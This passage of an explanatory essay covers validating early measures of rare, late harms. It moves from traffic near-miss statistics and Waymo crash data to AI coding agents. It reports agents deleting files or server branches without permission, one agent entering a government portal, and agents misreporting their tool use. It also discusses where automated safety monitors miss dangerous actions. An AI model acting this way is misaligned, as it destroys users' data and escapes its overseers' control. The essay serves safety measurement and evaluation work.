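Extreme value models of this kind predict contact, which could be two cars touching at walking pace or a car hitting a pedestrian at 60 km/h. Miovision (2025), which makes traffic cameras, tries to include severity by grading near misses by the energy of the collision that might have happened. Its automatic system recorded 616,854 near misses in a Canadian study. The top grade means at least an 85% chance of serious injury if the vehicles had collided. Engineers still need the extreme value model, or something like it, to estimate how likely the collision was.

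### Driverless cars

Developers of automated cars had to judge safety before their vehicles had driven far enough to have many crashes. By 2017, researchers had applied extreme value theory to these cars too, using time to collision and a measure of how hard a car would have to brake to avoid a crash.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven enough miles to count crashes directly. An early comparison by its own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), covered 7.14 million miles without a human driver and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, only about three in total. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles, enough to separate 11 types of crash. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction compared with human drivers was in collisions between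 vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96%.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

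By March 2026 the total had passed 220 million miles. EVwire reports Waymo's estimate that its cars had 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads, a reduction of 94%. That works out to about three such crashes, compared with 48 for human drivers. Allowing for chance in a count of three, the reduction is probably between 82% and 99%.

Nobody assigned trips to Waymo or to human drivers at random, so the result also depends on choosing the right human benchmark. That choice matters a great deal, since Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 0.10 in Phoenix. Still, the benchmark error would have to be very large to explain a difference of this size.

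Waymo's figures can also be used to test the accident triangle. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, or 707 fewer, which implies about 155 instead of 862. Human drivers have 18 injury crashes for every serious one, and Waymo's cars have about 50. If Waymo's cars had the human ratio, there would be only about a 3% chance of three or fewer serious crashes. So the ratio probably does change with the driver, and using all injury crashes as a surrogate would have underestimated the fall in serious ones. An error in that direction is reassuring, but another system could prevent minor crashes but not the worst ones.

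Crash counts are still too slow for judging software updates. At 4 million miles a week and the average rate so far, Waymo would have a serious crash about once every 18 weeks. If an update doubled that rate, it could be in use for years before anyone could be confident of the change from serious crashes alone. Injury crashes of all severities occur nearly three times a week, so a doubling of those would be clear within about three months. To detect a change sooner, the company needs near misses or simulations. The published comparisons don't show how well these methods work, because they measure crashes directly and don't check whether earlier near-miss measures predicted them.

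### Why researchers could check the method

Researchers could test near misses as a surrogate for crashes because both fall on the same measurable scale, the gap in time between road users, with a collision at zero. A camera can record thousands of gaps of 1 or 3 seconds before it records one collision. A near miss is also only seconds away from the crash it might have become. Researchers have therefore used the method for harms that are rare, but they have never had to use it for harms that take months to appear.

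The researchers also had a record of the harm itself, because police had been filing crash reports for years before anyone filmed the Indiana intersections. As soon as the researchers had analysed the video, they could compare their predictions with four years of outcomes. Drivers and police don't report every collision, but the reports did not depend on the cameras or the model.

Finally, there were many comparable sites. An engineer who studied only one could have misjudged the method, either thinking it remarkably accurate after studying the intersection with 6 recorded crashes and a prediction of 6.5, or abandoning it after filming the intersection with the queues.

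## Rare, late failures of AI agents: what a validated surrogate would need

The coding assistant that stops asking for confirmation is harder to judge than an intersection, because its worst failures are late as well as rare. During a two-week test, its users finish tasks faster and interrupt it less. Months later, a few of them look for a folder of research data or family photographs that the assistant deleted. Nobody keeps a complete record of such losses, and the people affected may not know which program was responsible.

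### A better agent and more lost files

The surrogate paradox could arise here in all three ways. Unchecked commands can do direct harm, skilled users probably both finish more tasks and keep better backups, and the new version may speed up one group of users while another group suffers the losses.

Improving an agent can increase the losses it causes, because users may check its work less. Suppose that over six months, the old version issues 20 commands per million users, each of which would destroy something irreplaceable belonging to a different user. Users stop half of these commands, so 10 people per million lose something. The new version issues only 15 such commands per million users, but it also makes far fewer of the small mistakes that used to keep people alert. They check less and stop only 10% of the destructive commands, so 13.5 people per million lose something, 35% more than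 before.

If the firm uses common errors as its surrogate, an index built on past records will probably get the direction of the effect on file losses wrong. Users who see few errors tend to be skilled, and skilled users lose fewer files, so the index would predict that reducing errors also reduces losses.

Anthropic's Claude Code is a real assistant that resembles this one. In its auto mode, users no longer approve each action, and a second language model instead checks the riskier actions and blocks those it judges destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that adopters on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. A two-week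 test could easily show gains like these.

The confirmation step seems to protect users less than one might expect. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. In a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, a research vendor replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, without telling the testers what it was measuring. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

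Replacing the prompts with an automatic check may therefore reduce losses. But the testers were not risking their own files, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic sells the product, and it has published no results from tracking users for months.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may reflect confounding. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged. If they flagged 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 3,000 of every million auto-mode sessions, the flagged sessions would include 63 seriously harmful ones per million manual sessions and 72 per million auto-mode sessions, which reverses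 the comparison. Anthropic did not publish how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode.

### How many users a validation study needs

To validate an early measurement for these losses, a firm would need to know the effects of many past features on both the measurement and the losses. Suppose 10 users per million suffer a severe failure over six months, and the true effects of past features on this rate have a standard deviation of 2 per million. A typical feature then raises or lowers the rate by about a fifth.

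With a million users in each arm of a test, chance gives the number of failures in each arm a variance of about 10. The difference between the arms has a noise variance of about 20, while the variance of the true effects is 2² = 4. The reliability ratio is therefore

4 / (4 + 20) ≈ 0.17

With *n* million users in each arm, the noise variance falls to 20/*n*. The last column of the table below shows the correlation that even a perfect surrogate would typically have with the observed effects.

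| Users per arm | Noise variance | Reliability | Correlation for a perfect surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 5 million | 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 20 million | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

To reach a reliability of 0.5, the firm has to keep two groups of 5 million people on different versions for six months for every past feature in its log. It also needs many features. If the surrogate's true R² is 0.6, the 95% interval for R² with 20 features tested at this size, after correcting for noise, would be about 0.04 to 1. With 100 features, it would still be about 0.3 to 0.9.

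The firm wouldn't need new users for each feature. The same 10 million people can take part in many tests at once if the firm assigns every feature independently and the features don't interact. The assumption that they don't interact is doubtful for agents. For example, the deletions by OpenAI's coding agent mostly occurred under one combination of settings.

The calculation also assumes that failures affect users independently, that the firm learns of every failure, and that everyone keeps their assigned version for six months. If a typical failure wipes a drive shared by five users, the noise variance is five times as large, so the firm needs 25 million users per arm for the same reliability. If instead the firm learns of only half the failures in both arms, it needs 10 million per arm.

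The standard deviation of 2 is a guess. If past features had varied with a standard deviation of 10 per million, a million users per arm would give a reliability of about 0.83. But a firm would usually withdraw a feature that doubled the rate of severe failures as soon as it noticed, so few such features would stay in use for six months.

Even a successful validation would apply only to agents like those in the log. Suppose that only one in 1,000 out-of-scope actions by past coding assistants destroyed something irreplaceable, because most of these actions affected projects with saved earlier versions. With 10,000 such actions per million users, that gives the 10 failures. A new agent that also manages email and cloud storage takes only 4,000 out-of-scope actions per million users, but one in 100 destroys something irreplaceable. The old relation predicts 4 failures per million users, while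 the true number is 40. Comparability has failed because each out-of-scope action is now ten times as likely to cause this harm.

Models may also change faster than a firm can complete such a study. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed conversations with four successive OpenAI models between August 2025 and March 2026. At that pace, a firm would replace the model at least once before a six-month test ended.

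### Failures that come to light late

A firm may also have to wait beyond the six months, because people can take a long time to discover a failure. In August 2026, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal about two months earlier, in June. In July 2026, Anthropic reported incidents that dated back to April. Neither case came from an A/B test of a product, so neither shows how a feature changes the rate of failures.

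Firms usually know less about what happens to ordinary users. Anderson and colleagues point out that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed someone's behaviour or solved their problem, because that would require following up. Similarly, a user may not notice that an agent deleted a folder until they need it.

Suppose users discover half of all losses within two months of their occurrence, half of the remainder within the next two, and so on. If losses occur evenly over a six-month test, users will have discovered about 58% of them when it ends. Waiting another six months would raise this to about 95%.

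The delay can also make a harmful version look safe. People who let an agent work alone may look through their files less often. If they took four months rather than two to discover half of their losses, they would know of only about 38% of them when the test ended. The new version would then show about 35% fewer known losses than the old one, even if both had destroyed the same number of files.

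### Early measurements of agent failures

A firm could instead track events that are more common than severe failures and occur earlier. One candidate is the out-of-scope action, meaning one the user did not authorize. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", possibly meaning only the copies on their own computer, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the shared-cluster job whose name seemed the closest match.

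An agent's out-of-scope actions can lead directly to losses, and they appear in its records immediately. Deciding which actions are out of scope is difficult because it depends on what the user meant. Anthropic had only 52 real examples for evaluating its automatic check, since each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person to notice and label it. The check missed 17% of them, about nine cases, so the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to.

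A raw count of blocked actions would be misleading. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If one action in 10,000 is out of scope, then in a million actions it would correctly block about 83 and wrongly block about 4,000. If a new version of the agent had half as many blocked actions, it might be behaving better, or the firm might only have made the check less prone to false alarms.

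A second candidate is the number of irreversible actions that an agent takes without permission. These are closer to the eventual harm, and a firm needs to judge only whether the user gave permission and whether anyone can undo the action. But a firm can't tell from the agent's commands alone whether another copy of the data exists, as it did for Nick Davidov's family photographs. Recording the state of a project before each risky command provides some of this information. For example, Anthropic's check now detects whether a project contains unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them.

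The firm could also count dangerous actions that users catch at confirmation, but this number could fall either because the agent proposed fewer dangerous actions or because users stopped reading. The firm could distinguish between these explanations by planting a known number of fake dangerous commands, as in the study of paid testers. This is harder in a version without a confirmation step, where the firm would have to show the planted commands in the agent's activity log and see whether users objected.

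User reversals, such as undoing an edit or restoring a file, are easy to count in both versions of an agent. But people can reverse only the mistakes they notice, and late losses come from mistakes they missed at the time. Fewer reversals could therefore mean either that the agent made fewer mistakes or that users checked its work less.

Interruptions have the same problem, since a higher rate may reflect closer supervision rather than a worse agent. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. New users more often approved each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and stepped in when something went wrong.

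Counting irreversible actions taken without permission seems the most promising of these measurements, because the count would not fall just because users paid less attention. It does not show how many dangerous actions users would have stopped, so a firm would also need the planted commands.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

An unwanted action may be too rare to appear in any test before release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such behaviour with extreme value theory, which traffic engineers also use to forecast crashes. Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, they estimated each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even if the behaviour never occurs in the test.

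The highest elicitation probability rises as a firm looks at more prompts. The method assumes that the logarithm of this probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is e⁻²⁰ among 100 prompts and e⁻¹⁰ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the method forecasts e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, for 10,000 prompts and e⁻²·⁵, or about 8%, for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the relation to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

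When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of misuse among 90,000 prompts, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of prompts they tried, 72% were this accurate, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. The misuse was giving instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances, and most of the experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one specific text. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking actions in multiple-choice questions, but those choices may not reflect what an agent does with real tools.

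Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users change. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that forecasts may be wrong even when the source stays the same. They tested 11 language models on real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that an answer began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models.

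They explain that a small test can miss an entire kind of risky prompt. In one experiment, they made 0.32% of the prompts powerful attacks designed to extract a secret password. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. A better formula will not help if the answers to common prompts carry little information about the answers to rare ones.

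Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models to make the forecasts more accurate, which reduced the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment. Training only for forecast accuracy can make a model less safe. In a variant without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method allowed only training changes that would lower a prompt's risk score.

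Other researchers have found a way to measure the probabilities themselves with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweighted them to estimate how often the original would give them. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in ten in the unsafe version and one in 10,000 in the original, each occurrence in the sample counts as one-thousandth of a case. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

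Angell and colleagues also found that innocuous rewording can shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million to 19% after another model rephrased the question. They studied single answers, not agents that take hundreds of actions, and used language models to classify answers as harmful.

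To forecast a new model's misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. Another model graded the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. After release, they checked their forecasts by applying the same grading to the new model's real conversations.

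When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model, mainly because many rates barely changed. Its largest error was in forecasting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the internet. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

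Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm researchers want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools, and gave it a copy of the relevant code and records of past tool use. Another model could then barely distinguish the simulated work from real work. They tested this on OpenAI employees' own coding, for which they had unusually complete records.

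Williams and colleagues write that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance is about 10%. They also warn that their results don't show that the method will work after a sudden, large change in what models can do.

All four papers forecast or measure behaviour rather than eventual harm. Williams and colleagues can check whether an agent misreported its work as often as they predicted, but not whether the misreporting harmed anyone. Their method could help a firm predict how often a new agent will delete files without permission, but the firm would need another way to find out how many of those deletions matter six months later.

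### Measuring each link or counting losses

One response is to validate each link between the agent's behaviour and the loss. A deleted file becomes a severe loss only if the agent deletes it without permission, nobody notices in time, no copy exists and the owner cannot replace it. Suppose that over six months, 20,000 users per million have a file deleted without permission. If half of them fail to notice in time, 1% of those have no copy, and a tenth of the remaining files are irreplaceable, then

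20,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10 severe losses per million users

The early links are common enough to measure in an ordinary test. In two weeks, about 1,540 users per million would have a file deleted without permission. With a million users in each arm, a 10% rise in that number would be about 2.7 times its standard error. After six months, a 10% rise in severe losses would be only 1 per million, with a standard error of about 4.5 per million. The firm could estimate the later links by checking a random sample of deletions for surviving copies and asking the owners what they had lost.

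This argument has a precedent in the hepatitis C surrogate, which regulators accept because the virus is directly in the disease pathway. A deleted file is similarly part of the harm, whereas a thumbs-up rating or a finished task is only indirectly related to it. Supporters can add that if a firm insists on counting severe losses, it may stop using the agent before the study ends.

But multiplying the averages can give the wrong answer, for the same reason that the surrogate paradox can arise when a treatment affects people differently. If the users without backups are also those who never check what the agent does, all of them will miss a deletion, instead of half. There would then be 20 severe losses per million, even though the averages are the same. The firm can reduce this error by measuring several links in the same people.

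The main reason to count outcomes is that a causal chain can leave out some harms. The drugs in CAST suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended, but more patients died. Similarly, a chain built around deleted files would miss the harm from an agent that published a password or entered a government portal. Even if the firm measures every link precisely, its estimate covers only the harm that comes through that chain. To claim that a new agent does not increase severe harm overall, the firm has to observe severe harm in people who used the agent and in a comparable group who did not.

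Each argument is right about a different decision. If a new version doubles the number of unrequested deletions and nothing suggests that users notice more of them, the firm has good reason to stop the release without waiting for users to lose photographs. If deletions fall by half, the firm can reasonably prefer the new version on that measure, but the drop isn't enough to call it safe.

### Releasing without a validated surrogate

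A long holdout remains the most direct source of evidence, but it has to be large. Suppose a firm with 100 million users keeps a random 1% on the old version, which causes 10 severe losses per million users over six months. If the new version doubles that rate, the firm has about a 70% chance of detecting the difference. If it raises the rate by a fifth, the chance is about 7%, even though the new version would cause almost 200 extra losses. The firm would need about 12 million people, split equally between the two versions, to have a good chance of ruling out an 80% increase, the first limit the FDA set for diabetes drugs.

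For a feature like auto mode, a firm could randomly assign the default and still let users change it. Comparing all users by their assigned default would avoid the confounding that arises when users choose. Anthropic's announcement does not mention such a holdout.

The firm could also link later reports to old tests. It would record which version each person had and what the agent did, and when someone reported a loss months later, it would check whether the deletion occurred during a test. This helps with losses discovered late, but not with losses caused after the test, once everyone has the same version. The firm would also learn little from one test. At 10 losses per million users over six months, it would expect a two-week test with a million users per arm to lead to about 0.8 losses in each arm. If it pooled 50 such tests of features that gave the agent more freedom, it would expect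 about 38 losses per arm, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about three-quarters.

Users who suspect the assistant are more likely to report a loss, and their suspicion may depend on which version they used. The firm should therefore also ask a random sample of users from each arm, in the same words, whether they have lost anything. It would have to keep detailed records of the agent's actions for many months, which could put users' privacy at risk.

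Worst-case bounds can help when the late outcome is missing. Hsiao and colleagues compare their method to asking how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to reverse a study's conclusion. In the example at the start of this section, the new version issued 15 destructive commands per million users instead of 20. It causes more losses than the old version if the share of these commands that users stop falls from 50% to below a third. A firm can use planted commands to check whether the share has fallen that far. Such a fall is plausible because Anthropic's testers stopped less than a third as many commands late in a session as at the start.

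A bound based only on the absence of reports would be weak. If none of a million users loses anything in two weeks, the firm can be 95% confident that the loss rate is below about 3 per million users per two weeks. At that rate, about 39 users per million could still lose something over six months, even if users discover every loss immediately.

The firm can make the worst case less harmful by changing the product. For example, the agent could move files to a protected folder for a year instead of deleting them. Most users who discovered a loss within that year could then recover the file, and the firm would not need to predict how often the agent makes mistakes. This wouldn't help with leaked passwords or data the agent deletes on someone else's server.

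Finally, a firm can release the agent in stages and withdraw it if harm appears. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an early release as a research preview for Team users. Auto mode became the default for individual and Team subscribers in August 2026, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. These stages limit how many people a faulty version can affect, but subscribers to different plans may not be comparable. If the firm randomly chooses who gets the new version first, each stage is also an experiment.

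Each stage of the release has to last longer than it takes people to discover a loss. Suppose a firm has 10 million users, the new version causes 30 severe losses per million users over six months, and each loss takes three months to come to light. If everyone gets the new version immediately, it will cause about 150 losses before the first report. If the firm starts with 1% of users and waits three months, it can expect one or two losses in that time, but there is about a 22% chance that there will be none and the firm will expand the release.

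Waiting does harm if the new version is safer, as Anthropic's tests suggest auto mode may be. Suppose the new version would cut severe losses from 10 to 5 per million users over six months. Keeping 99% of the 10 million users on the old version for another three months would allow about 25 losses that an immediate release would have prevented.
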